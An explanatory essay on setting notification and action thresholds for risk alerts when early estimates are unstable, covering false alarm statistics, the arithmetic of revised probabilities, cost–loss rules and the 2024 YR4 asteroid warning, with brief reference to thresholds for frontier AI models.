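# Notification thresholds for risk alerts when early estimates are unstable

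## What a notification threshold does and how it can fail

A notification threshold is a level of estimated risk, set in advance, at which an organisation must tell named people about a danger. Agencies have set such thresholds for asteroids, earthquakes, storms, volcanoes and epidemics, and AI developers and lawmakers have more recently set comparable ones for advanced AI models. But early estimates of a risk are often poor. In *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032*, a notice dated 29 January 2025, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) told the United Nations that the asteroid had a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth. This was above the agreed threshold of 1%. The UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs passes such warnings on to member states. Less than four weeks later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004%.

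The first notice was a false alarm in the usual sense, an alert after which the feared event does not happen, but it was not a mistake. In it, IAWN gave almost 99% odds of a safe pass and wrote that the impact probability would more likely fall back below the threshold than rise. With a threshold as low as 1%, most alerts should be false alarms. Estimates are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that one in ten of all events given a 10% chance happens. Calibrated alerts issued at exactly 1% are false alarms 99 times in 100.

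Such a threshold makes sense only because the people notified have to do little in response. An action threshold, usually higher, is the level at which someone takes a costly protective step, such as evacuating a town. IAWN (2025) gives an agreed threshold of 10% for starting to plan on the ground, compared with 1% for notification. Aid agencies also use action thresholds. PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action* describes relief work that is funded in advance and begins once a forecast crosses a level the agencies have already agreed on.

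An alert scale ranks several levels, often labelled by colour, and ties each to criteria and usually to a response. Many systems also need a stand-down level, at which the organisation withdraws the alert. This may be lower than the level that triggers the alert, so that small changes in an estimate near the threshold don't repeatedly switch the alert on and off. IAWN uses the same level, 1%, to issue and withdraw alerts.

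It also matters who receives the alert. Officials can work with a bare probability, ask for more observations and wait. Members of the public mostly need to know what to do, and everyone sees when a public alert is withdrawn. The World Meteorological Organization's new rules for national warning services cover both groups. *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress* (Saulo, 2026) lists authorities, disaster managers and the general public as people the services must inform. The audiences are hard to keep separate. IAWN addressed its asteroid notices to two international bodies, but anyone can read them on its website.

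### What the line is drawn on

Some thresholds are probabilities. A probability alone doesn't measure how bad the event would be, so IAWN also requires the object to be more than roughly 10 metres across. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) similarly defines a risk threshold by both the likelihood and the severity of harm. It cites the British nuclear industry, where the regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Such a threshold directly limits the risk people worry about, but someone has to calculate the probability, and where the science is young that calculation may be very unreliable.

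Other thresholds use measured quantities, such as the height of a river or the magnitude of an earthquake. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. People can check a measurement and seldom argue about it for long. But the quantity is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the risk, and it can come to track the risk less closely. Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy and recommend it only as a first filter, which is useful because developers know the figure early.

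A third approach is to write criteria in words and have experts judge whether the facts meet them. Volcano observatories commonly do this. *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (Papale, 2017) describes scales of three to five levels, which scientists assign from their observations and knowledge of the volcano. Experts can consider evidence that no instrument records, but two competent experts can assign different levels to the same volcano.

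### False alarms and missed warnings

In an invented example, a flood service watches a river for 1,000 weeks and issues an alert in any week when an upstream gauge reads 5 metres or more. A town downstream floods in 20 of the 1,000 weeks.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 (hits) | 49 (false alarms) | 65 |
| No alert | 4 (missed warnings) | 931 (correct negatives) | 935 |
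| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A missed warning is an event for which no alert came, or for which the alert came too late to be useful. The time between the alert and the event is the lead time. If people need an hour to leave a town, a flood counts as a missed warning when the alert reaches them only ten minutes before the water.

Three figures summarise the table:

- Share of events warned of: 16 of 20 floods, or 80%.
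- False alarm ratio: 49 of 65 alerts, or 75%.
- False alarm rate: 49 of 980 weeks without a flood, or 5%.

The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate have similar names but very different values. A townsman who remembers that three in four alerts came to nothing is describing the ratio. The service can truthfully reply with the rate, that it sounded the alarm in only one quiet week in twenty. The two differ so much because quiet weeks outnumber floods by 49 to 1, so false alarms in even a small share of quiet weeks can outnumber the correct alerts. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a training page for forecasters, compares the rate to false positives on a medical test. Even specialists need reminding of the difference. The journal *Weather and Forecasting* published a *Corrigendum* (2009) titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?",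 and its authors had also laid out their two-by-two table the wrong way round in an earlier paper.

A fourth figure, the share of all calls that were right, is best avoided. The flood service was right in 947 weeks of 1,000, but it would have been right in 980 if it had never issued an alert. Tornado forecasts from 1884 had the same problem. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the counts for these forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. A critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

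Suppose the service now changes its threshold, or keeps it and improves its information by combining gauge readings with rainfall data. The counts are again invented.

| | Hits | Missed warnings | False alarms | Share warned of | False alarm rate | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 5 m | 16 | 4 | 49 | 80% | 5% | 75% |
| Line at 4.5 m | 19 | 1 | 147 | 95% | 15% | 89% |
| Line at 5.5 m | 11 | 9 | 10 | 55% | 1% | 48% |
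| Gauge and rainfall data combined | 18 | 2 | 12 | 90% | 1% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches three more floods but adds 98 false alarms, while raising it removes 39 false alarms but leaves five more floods without a warning. Only the last row has both more floods caught and fewer false alarms than the first. A service can thus warn of a larger share of events by issuing more alerts, without predicting floods any better, which is why the Developmental Testbed Center's *High-Resolution Hurricane Test* advises reading that share together with the false alarm ratio.

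*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases with eye pressure, which doctors measure to detect glaucoma. In its illustrative figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. Any cutoff in that range produces false alarms or missed cases, and usually both. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more diseased eyes. The paper also gives illustrative figures for breast cancer. If doctors follow up every woman whose estimated chance of cancer exceeds 5%, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they find 95 and wrongly alarm 50.

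Better evidence shrinks the overlap and reduces both errors, but only up to a point. Papale distinguishes uncertainty that comes from ignorance, which more study can in principle reduce, from the irreducible randomness of the process itself. He argues that volcanoes have a good deal of this randomness. Even with the best evidence it can get, a service still has to choose which error it would rather make. That choice depends on how common the event is and how serious each error would be.

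### Why early estimates move

The simplest cause is a shortage of data. When an estimate is based on only a few observations, each new one can change it a lot in either direction. IAWN based its January notice on about a month of sightings and expected observations over the following weeks to narrow the uncertainty.

The first data may also be unrepresentative. Early in an outbreak, doctors test people sick enough to come to hospital, so the disease looks deadlier than it is. At the same time, some patients already counted as cases may die later, which would push the early fatality rate down.

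Instruments can saturate, or stop responding above a certain level. A river gauge whose scale ends at 4.5 metres shows 4.5 metres for every larger flood. A warning system that relies on such an instrument gets good readings on ordinary days but not during the events that matter most.

Finally, a count can cross a threshold because the counting method changed. If a health ministry widens its definition of a case, the count jumps overnight although nobody else has fallen ill. If that jump takes the count over the threshold, the alert is a false alarm unless the old definition was too narrow.

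These causes produce two kinds of error, which need different remedies. Random error scatters estimates on both sides of the true value. For example, the flood service's threshold is 5 metres, and its gauge readings might scatter around the true height with a standard deviation of half a metre. With the river at 4.8 metres, about a third of single readings would be above the threshold, but the average of sixteen independent readings would be above it only about one time in twenty. Waiting for more readings therefore reduces random error, if the lead time allows it.

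Averaging repeated readings does not remove a consistent error in one direction. If the gauge always reads half a metre low, a river at 5.4 metres shows as 4.9, and sixteen readings will all show 4.9. Repetition only makes the service more confident in the wrong number. If the service knows the size of the error, it can correct the readings. If it knows only the direction, it can add a safety margin by setting the trigger below the level that matters, here perhaps at 4.5 metres. The margin causes extra false alarms in weeks when the gauge happens to be right.

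### Fixing the line in advance

One advantage of a fixed threshold over deciding case by case whether a danger deserves an alert is speed. Every hour that officials spend arguing over whether a forecast is serious enough leaves an hour less to prepare. OCHA (2025), the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, cites the view that aid ahead of a disaster works best when the parties have agreed on the triggers and activities beforehand, so that the money moves fast.

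Another reason to set thresholds in advance is that, once an estimate is uncomfortably high, anyone who stands to lose from an alert has a motive to decide that it is not so high after all. Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds set in advance guard against motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, and help to make sure that people act on the estimates they have commissioned. When alert levels are left to judgement, as on the volcano scales, they can become subject to negotiation. Papale quotes a study of five American observatories in which changing the alert level involved "a complex negotiation of perceived social and environmental risks".

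However, a numerical threshold shifts some of the pressure to the estimate. Koessler and colleagues themselves warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. An analyst who knows that 1% triggers a notice and 0.9% does not has a reason to recheck the assumptions, and to stop once the answer is 0.9%. The threshold thus biases estimates downward, and it protects against pressure only to the extent that the people making the estimate can resist it.

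A published threshold makes it easier to hold an organisation accountable, because anyone can later compare the date the estimate crossed the threshold with the date the organisation issued an alert. If there was no published threshold, an organisation that stayed silent can always say the risk had not seemed high enough.

The main objection to a fixed threshold is that it cannot take account of circumstances nobody foresaw when it was set. Suppose the river stands at 4 metres and an engineer finds a crack in the flood wall. The town is in danger, but a rule based on river height would not trigger a notification. The rule can also trigger an unnecessary one, for example, when the gauge reads 5.2 metres but the operators of a dam upstream have just closed its gates. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, treats the right threshold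 as one that suits a given situation and purpose, but a threshold set years ago was chosen for the situations people had in mind then. For AI, where risk estimates are still highly unreliable, Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not be the sole basis for them.

Papale goes further and objects to dividing risk into alert levels at all. He argues that the boundary between yellow and orange is imposed by scientists and doesn't exist in the volcano. Because officials act when the colour changes, the scientists end up making decisions that belong to elected authorities. He would have them report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Yet he accepts alert levels where speed is crucial, as in warnings to aircraft about volcanic ash, and where the protective measures are cheap.

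That exception covers much of what notification thresholds are for. The objection is strongest against a rule that orders an evacuation, since a wrong evacuation is expensive and irreversible. A rule that makes one office telephone another leaves the second office free to weigh the cracked wall or the closed dam. A duty to notify at 5 metres also need not forbid notifying at 4. An organisation that treats its threshold as a minimum can still warn of a danger the rule left out, but it can no longer stay silent above the threshold when it has good reason to think the number is wrong.

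## How a revised probability behaves at a fixed line

When an alert threshold is a probability, any revision of the estimate could push it over the threshold, and forecasters may revise it dozens of times before the danger arrives or passes. If the estimates are calibrated, fairly simple arithmetic gives limits on how often the estimate will cross the threshold and how many of the alerts will be for dangers that never arrive. The same arithmetic helps to choose the threshold.

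### Why a good estimate has no predictable drift

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a flood next month at 10%, but expects that tomorrow's estimate will on average be 15%. Then she already has reason to think that 10% is too low, and she should give 15% today. An estimate that uses everything she knows must equal the average of the estimates she might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its probability. If *p*<sub>t</sub> is the estimate at time *t*, and E stands for such a weighted average, then

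E[*p*<sub>t+1</sub> | everything known at time *t*] = *p*<sub>t</sub>

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The standard example is the fortune of a gambler who makes only fair bets. *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous, 2013) cites a theorem that the probability of any event, recalculated as information accumulates, always forms a martingale. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses. It starts at 25%. After the first toss it is either 50% or zero, with equal probability, so its average is still 25%.

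The next estimate may still be more likely to move one way than the other. An asteroid with a 1% chance of impact might have nine chances in ten of dropping to zero after the next observations and one in ten of rising to 10%. A fall is much more likely than a rise, but the average is still 1%. IAWN could therefore expect the probability for 2024 YR4 to fall and still publish 1.3%. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which uses the martingale property to test AI agents, says a rational agent can't predict the direction of its next update. Strictly, the agent may know which direction is more likely, but the average change it expects must be zero.

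### How often an estimate reaches the threshold

Let the estimate now be *p*, let the threshold be a higher figure *c*, and let *q* be the chance that the estimate ever reaches *c*. Imagine freezing the estimate at the moment it first reaches *c*, and otherwise following it to the end. Since the estimate has no drift, freezing it does not change its average, which remains *p*. In a fraction *q* of cases the frozen value is *c* or more, and in the rest the final value is at least zero. The average is therefore at least *q* × *c*, which gives

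*q* ≤ *p* / *c*

If the estimated probability of a danger starts at 0.05%, the chance that it ever reaches 1% is at most 0.0005 / 0.01, or 5%, no matter how many times it is revised. Jean Ville published this result in 1939, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, proves it the same way, by stopping at the first crossing. In *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) apply it to forecasts of yes-or-no events. They show that the chance is exactly *p*/*c*, the starting probability divided by the threshold, when the estimate moves smoothly until the answer is known, and can be lower when the estimate jumps over the threshold.

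Aldous checked a version of the result against prediction-market prices for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay 100 if a candidate wins, so the price can be read as a percentage chance. Suppose a trader buys each candidate's contract when its price first reaches 20. Exactly one contract will pay 100, and if the bets are fair the trader breaks even on average, so the expected number of candidates who ever reach 20 is five. Five candidates reached 20 and three reached 33.3, both as expected, but ten reached 12.5, where the expected number was eight. Aldous concludes that the number of candidates who rose and fell that year was scarcely more than one should expect from a race with no clear favourite, although many commentators thought it unusual.

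### False alarms and late warnings

If 100,000 separate dangers each have a starting estimate of 0.05%, and the estimates are calibrated, about 50 of the events will happen. The table gives the largest average number of alerts at three thresholds, assuming that before each event is due, observation always establishes whether it will happen.

| Threshold | Alerts | Real events among them | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
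|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 4,950 | 99% |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The 99% in the first row matches the figure given earlier for calibrated alerts at 1%. The share of false alerts is a little lower when estimates jump over the threshold. If they typically go from 0.5% to 3%, then 3% of the alerts precede a real event, so 97% are false.

If estimates are calibrated, about 1% of alerts issued at 1% come true, even when each alert is sent the moment the estimate crosses that threshold. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) explains that calibrated odds stay calibrated under any rule for when to stop, provided that the starting assumptions do not depend on the rule. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) describes a test of this by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who simulated 40,000 experiments and stopped each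 one when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or after 25 samples. The odds still matched how often each hypothesis was true. Calibration does not extend to peaks identified in hindsight, since none of the dangers whose estimates peaked at 1% and then fell to zero happened.

All 50 real events appear in every row of the table because an estimate that ends at 100% has to pass every lower threshold on the way. A high threshold therefore still produces an alert for every real event, but with less lead time. Suppose the estimate for one of these events doubles each month, from 1% to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. A service with a 1% threshold issues its alert at once, while a service with a 10% threshold issues it four months later. If people need six months to prepare and the event is eight months away, the second alert comes two months too late.

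Many dangerous events happen before observations have settled whether they will. Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 estimates stand at 0.5%, having never been higher, when the event is due. Ten of those events will happen with no alert, even though the estimates are calibrated. Raising the threshold then leaves more events with no alert, as well as more with a late one, as it did for the river gauge in the earlier flood example.

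### Choosing a threshold from costs

Whether a false alarm ratio of 99% is acceptable depends on what an alert costs and what it can save. Suppose a protective step costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* if the event comes. Without the step, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, so the step is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / *L*

This is the cost–loss rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasting, traces the model behind it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). The loss in the rule, *L*, should include only avoidable loss. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a guide from the American weather agency, notes that people who act in time may still suffer a "mitigated loss" when the event comes. If a flood does 1,500 of damage to an unprepared town and 500 to a prepared one, *L* is 1,000.

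People with different costs need different thresholds. In *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015), users should act on a 10% forecast of rain only if their cost is less than 10% of the loss. The same rule applies to checking work before release. In *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), an answer with a 30% chance of containing a fault goes to a reviewer if the review costs 20% of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, but not if it costs 40%. An agency that sets a single public threshold can also publish the probability, so that people with unusual costs can apply their own thresholds.

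The rule compares averages, which can mislead when the loss would be ruinous. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* lecture notes warn that a small chance of catastrophe may never reach the cost–loss ratio, even though the event would bankrupt the client. For example, a farmer might pay 10,000 to protect a crop worth a million, which gives a threshold of 1%. If losing the crop would also mean losing the farm, he may reasonably count the loss as three million, which lowers the threshold to 0.33%.

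### A notice before the action

The cost–loss rule can set the thresholds for both a cheap early notice and an expensive later action. Suppose the action costs 100 and avoids a loss of 1,000. The action threshold is then 100 / 1,000, or 10%. If the event is coming, an office that acts in time saves a net 900.

A notice costs 1, mostly in staff time, and raises the chance that the office is ready to act from, say, 0.6 to 0.7. It saves 0.1 × 900 = 90 on average if the event comes, and nothing if it doesn't. The office should receive the notice when *p* × 90 is more than 1, so when *p* is above about 1.1%. Notices at that level are worth sending even though at most one in nine will be followed by an estimate of 10%, since 1.1 / 10 is about 0.11, and the rest will never lead to any action.

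The figure of 90 holds only if the office, once ready, can wait until it knows the event is coming. If it has to act when the estimate reaches 50%, it will act about twice for every real event and pay each time. The notice is then worth 80 if the event occurs, and the threshold rises to 1.25%. If it has to act at 20%, it will act five times for every real event, the notice is worth 50, and the threshold is 2%.

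The result depends much more on how much harm the notice does. A public notice that does 20 units of harm through alarm and lost trade is worth sending only when the probability is above 22%. That is higher than the action threshold, so it no longer makes sense to send a notice as a separate first step.

### Withdrawing an alert

The *p*/*c* bound also applies after a service withdraws an alert. If the service stands down when the estimate falls to a level *a*, the chance that the estimate ever returns to the notification threshold *c* is at most *a*/*c*. With a notification threshold of 1%, up to half of withdrawn alerts may have to be reissued if the stand-down level is 0.5%, and at most one in ten if it is 0.1%. When both levels are the same, as in the asteroid network's rule, the bound is 100%, so it does not limit the chance that an alert will switch on and off.

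Repeated returns soon become unlikely. A second return requires the estimate to climb to *c*, fall back to *a* and climb again, so its chance is at most (*a*/*c*)<sup>2</sup>, and the chance of *k* returns is at most (*a*/*c*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For levels of 0.5% and 1%, the chance of three returns is at most one in eight. This bound is a form of an inequality Lester Dubins published in 1962. *Agent-Based Models for Two Stocks with Superhedging* (2025) points out that the bound depends only on the ratio of the two levels. Leike and Hutter (2014), in *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, note that the same reasoning limits how often a person can change their mind about a hypothesis as evidence comes in.

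Aldous counted how often a Republican candidate's price fell from 20 to 10, and found seven such falls among five candidates, where theory predicts eight. Newt Gingrich's price did it twice within about two months, which is roughly what one should expect, even though it looks erratic on a chart.

A lower stand-down level keeps alerts in force for longer, and most of them are false alarms, but fewer people relax just before a real event. When a service withdraws alerts at a probability of 0.5%, the event still happens in one in 200 cases, compared with one in 1,000 at 0.1%. The lower level is better for a notice between offices, which costs almost nothing to keep open. When an alert keeps a town empty, each extra day is expensive, so the service may do better to withdraw it sooner and accept a larger chance of having to repeat it.

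### Waiting for confirmation

A service can also wait after the first crossing and issue the alert only if the next observation supports it. Suppose an estimate has just reached 1%, and an observation due in a week has an 80% chance of lowering it to zero and a 20% chance of raising it to 5%. Waiting cuts the number of alerts by four-fifths on average and lowers the false alarm ratio from 99% to 95%. Every real event still gets an alert, but with a week less lead time. The second estimate has to use new observations, because rerunning the same data adds no evidence.

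The value of waiting depends on how much loss people can still avoid afterwards. Take the action that costs 100 and avoids 1,000, and suppose that a short wait will show for certain whether the event is coming. Acting now gains 1,000*p* − 100 on average. If action after the wait avoids only *S*, waiting gains *p* × (*S* − 100), because the office pays for the action only when it needs it. Acting now is better when

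*p* > 100 / (1,100 − *S*)

| Loss still avoidable after the wait (*S*) | Act now if the estimate is above |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% (always wait) |
| 900 | 50% |
| 600 | 20% |
| 100 or less | 10% |

At an estimate of 20%, for example, acting now gains 100 on average. Waiting gains 180 if the delay does no harm, and 100 if it reduces the avoidable loss to 600. If waiting would leave no loss worth acting to prevent, the threshold is 10%, as in the cost–loss rule. That rule therefore gives the right threshold at the last useful moment to act. The best threshold is higher before then, because the office can still learn more without losing much by waiting, but the threshold falls as that moment approaches.

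Real cases usually offer several chances to wait, each with partial information. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. They start at the last useful moment, where the answer is simple, and work backwards. At each step, they compare the gain from acting now with the average gain from waiting and making the best choices later. A service can approximate the result with a short table of thresholds, such as 20% a week ahead and 10% on the last day, and still fix the whole rule in advance.

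An early notice also lets an office wait longer before deciding whether to act. If an evacuation takes three days to prepare and one day to carry out, an unprepared office must decide four days ahead, while one that prepared after an early notice can wait until the day before, when the estimate will be better. This is a strong reason to keep the notification threshold low even when most notices come to nothing.

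### What breaks these results

This arithmetic assumes calibrated estimates, and real ones may not be. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) gives the cost–loss threshold as the best for a perfectly calibrated forecast, but does not apply it directly as an operating threshold. One common error is a wrong base rate, the frequency of the event from which the forecaster starts. If the assumed base rate is five times too high, so are the odds after any evidence. An estimate of 1% should then be about 0.2%, and 99.8% of alerts at 1% will be false alarms. If the base rate is five times too low, an estimate of 1% stands for nearly 5%, and alerts come later than they should. More evidence makes this error matter less, but a notification threshold applies mostly to estimates made before much evidence exists. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*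 accepts Rouder's finding that odds stay calibrated whenever one stops collecting evidence, but only for some kinds of starting assumption.

People also revise their estimates too much. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement by squaring each change in an estimate and adding up the squares. For a calibrated forecaster who eventually learns the answer, the total must on average equal *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first estimate. In the coin example that is 3/16. They applied the measure to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than there should have been. Neglecting base rates and overreacting to news can both produce excess movement. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) adds that the error depends on the strength of the evidence. If forecasters make too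 much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, a fixed threshold will produce extra false alarms early on and late alerts for real events.

The results also no longer hold when the method changes, as with the widened case definition mentioned earlier. Forecasters who know that a change is coming and which way it will move the figure should already have adjusted today's estimate. The way estimates are published also affects whether the results hold. A service that publishes a seven-day average will report a steady climb for a week after a single jump, so anyone who knows the method can predict the next figure. A service that rounds to whole percentages will publish 0.6% as 1%.

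Market prices are biased upward at the low probabilities where notification thresholds lie. Aldous explains that a trader who sells a contract at 3 that pays out 100 must deposit 97 to cover a possible loss. Even someone certain that the event won't happen may not want to tie up that money for a year, so nobody pushes the price down to zero. A 1% threshold on such a price could trigger alerts for almost any event, even a very unlikely one.

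The pressure to keep a figure at 0.9%, described earlier, has the same effect. If an agency keeps the figure there until the evidence forces a move to 4% in a single step, its estimate drifts upwards predictably, and real events cross the threshold late. An agency that fears blame for staying silent may bias its estimates upwards instead, and then more than 5% of its cases could go from 0.05% to 1%.

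Outsiders can look for such faults in past estimates. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner examined the win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published during 1,832 American football games and 8,261 basketball games from 2018 to 2024. If the estimates are calibrated and neither team starts above 90%, the eventual loser should reach 90% in at most about one game in nine. They scored each game by how high the loser's probability had climbed, given the starting odds, on a scale where calibrated estimates would put no more than about 10% of games in the most extreme tenth. The share was 8.6% in football, which is consistent with calibration, and 13.1% in basketball, which is far too high to be chance in so large a sample. The basketball estimates may react too strongly to each score, though Pipping-Gamón and Wyner note that rounding, smoothing or delays in the published figures could also be responsible.

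For rare dangers, revisions are more useful evidence than outcomes. A service that issues 100 calibrated alerts at 1% should expect one real event and has a 37% chance of seeing none, so the outcomes are little help in judging whether the 1% was right. But if the dangers it published at 0.9% average 1.5% at the next revision, a few dozen cases may be enough to show that it was holding the figure down.

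## Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the one per cent rule

The threshold for an asteroid warning is a calculated probability, so the arithmetic of revised estimates applies more directly to asteroids than to most other dangers. The International Asteroid Warning Network first used its 1% rule outside an exercise in January 2025, for 2024 YR4, an object about 60 metres across.

### From a few positions to a probability

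Telescopes record an asteroid's position against the stars at known times. From several such positions, analysts calculate an orbit, which takes six numbers to describe. Each position has a small error, so a range of orbits fits the data. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (D'Abramo, 2010) explains that monitoring centres sample orbits from this range, using what they know about the errors, and calculate the probability that the true orbit ends in a collision.

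A tiny error in an asteroid's estimated orbit mostly changes how far along the orbit the asteroid is predicted to be years later, so its possible positions on a given day form a long, thin strip. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, searched old images for the asteroid and calculated that on one night in 2016 the strip was more than 8,000 times as long as it was wide.

The chance of impact is roughly the share of the strip that the Earth covers. Suppose the strip is 1,000,000 km long, the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on it, and the Earth, about 12,700 km wide, lies across it. Ignoring the pull of the Earth's gravity, the chance of impact is 1.3%. New observations then cut the strip to 400,000 km. There is a 40% chance that the shorter strip still includes the Earth, in which case the probability of impact rises to 3.2%, and a 60% chance that it doesn't, in which case the probability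 falls to zero. The weighted average is still 1.3%, as it must be for a calibrated estimate.

The impact probability therefore rises as long as the Earth stays within the shrinking strip, and collapses once the Earth is outside it. D'Abramo describes this rise and fall as typical. Most asteroids are ruled out early and attract no attention. Newspapers report on those for which the Earth has stayed within the strip through several revisions. Until the last revision, an asteroid that will narrowly miss looks just like one that will hit.

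### The Torino and Palermo scales

Astronomers use the Torino Scale to tell the public how much attention an asteroid deserves. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of impact with the size of the object. Deen and Lam explain that nearly all asteroids with a calculated chance of impact stay at level 0. That level covers anything smaller than about 20 metres, however likely it is to hit. It also covers larger objects with a chance of impact below 1 in 1,000, a limit that falls as size increases. A few asteroids a year reach level 1, usually for a short time. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction, and it warrants attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away.

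Specialists also use the Palermo Scale, which compares a predicted impact with the ordinary risk from all asteroids of at least that size over the same period. If *p* is the probability of the predicted impact, *f* is the average number of such impacts per year and *T* is the number of years until the predicted date, the score is

log<sub>10</sub>( *p* / (*f* × *T*) )

Suppose asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth once every 5,000 years on average, and a predicted impact is eight years away. The ordinary risk over those eight years is 0.16%. A predicted probability of 0.16% scores 0, one of 1.6% scores +1, and one of 0.0016% scores −2.

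The score depends on a background rate that scientists don't know well. D'Abramo uses an approximation of 20 × *D*<sup>−2.4</sup> impacts a year for asteroids at least *D* metres across, or one impact in roughly 900 years for a diameter of 60 metres. Davide Farnocchia, an orbit analyst at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used a much longer interval of about 5,000 years for 2024 YR4 in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, his slides for a February 2025 meeting. That interval raises the score for the same prediction by about 0.7.

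### The agreed thresholds

*International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) Update* (Fast, 2024) set out the notification thresholds of a 1% impact probability and a size of 10 metres three months before the discovery of 2024 YR4. If astronomers know only an object's brightness, they use a brightness roughly equivalent to 10 metres. The network notifies the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs and the chair of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a forum of space agencies that would recommend ways to deflect an asteroid. Network members also inform their own governments.

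The space agencies' criteria for starting to plan a mission are a chance of impact above 1%, a size above 50 metres and a predicted impact date within 50 years. These are separate from the 10% threshold for planning on the ground. Borzych (2025) reports them in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA that draws on interviews with 36 specialists and some 900 emails. Borzych describes the criteria as guidance that leaves the agencies free to wait. Missions take years to build, which is a good reason to start planning them at a lower probability than an evacuation.

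### Two months of estimates

A survey telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Italian service NEODyS each calculate impact probabilities independently. The table gives the main estimates, mostly from Borzych.

| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 | Event |
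|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | Discovery and first estimates |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | NASA's estimate, still rising |
| 27 January | 1.2% or 1.3% | All three centres pass 1% |
| 29 January | 1.3% | The network sends its first notice |
| Early February | 1.9% | Mission planners decide to wait |
| 18 February | 3.1% | NASA's estimate peaks |
| 20–21 February | below 1% | New observations move the strip off the Earth |
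| 24 February | 0.004% | The network sends its final notice |

The centres' first estimates differed by less than 20%, but that was enough for two of them to put the asteroid at Torino level 1 while NASA left it at 0. In late January the gap was wider, with NASA's centre at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA's centre at 0.99%. The analysts met on 22 and 23 January to compare how they weighted observations, which ones they rejected and how they handled timing errors. According to Farnocchia, they agreed that minor differences were acceptable "but 1% should be crossed at the same time". All three passed 1% on 27 January. IAWN gives 1.2% for that day, while *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) gives 1.3%.

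Waiting until all the centres' estimates cross the threshold avoids a public argument about whose estimate counts. But it can delay the centre with the highest estimate, and it gives analysts a reason to adjust their choices until the figures match. Borzych writes that the centres checked one another's data but kept their own methods. Any delay was a few days, and the possible impact was almost eight years away. If an asteroid were due in two weeks, waiting for agreement could use up much of the warning time.

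Few of the people who had to act were surprised when the estimate crossed 1%. NASA's planetary defence office had warned a senior official on 22 January that this might happen soon, and on 27 January it told the network's steering committee to expect a meeting. NASA notified other American agencies on the evening of 28 January, the network sent its notice a day later, and the UN office passed it on to member states on 30 January.

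The estimate kept rising into February. No new observations came in around the full Moon, from 9 to 15 February. On 18 February NASA added one position from each of two telescopes and got 3.1%, while ESA's centre had 2.8% and NEODyS 2.3%. For an asteroid whose estimate starts at 0.05%, the *p*/*c* bound puts the chance of ever reaching 3.1% at no more than 1.6%. On the evening of 18 February, newer positions pointed to a fall to 2.5%, and two days later the estimate was well below 1%.

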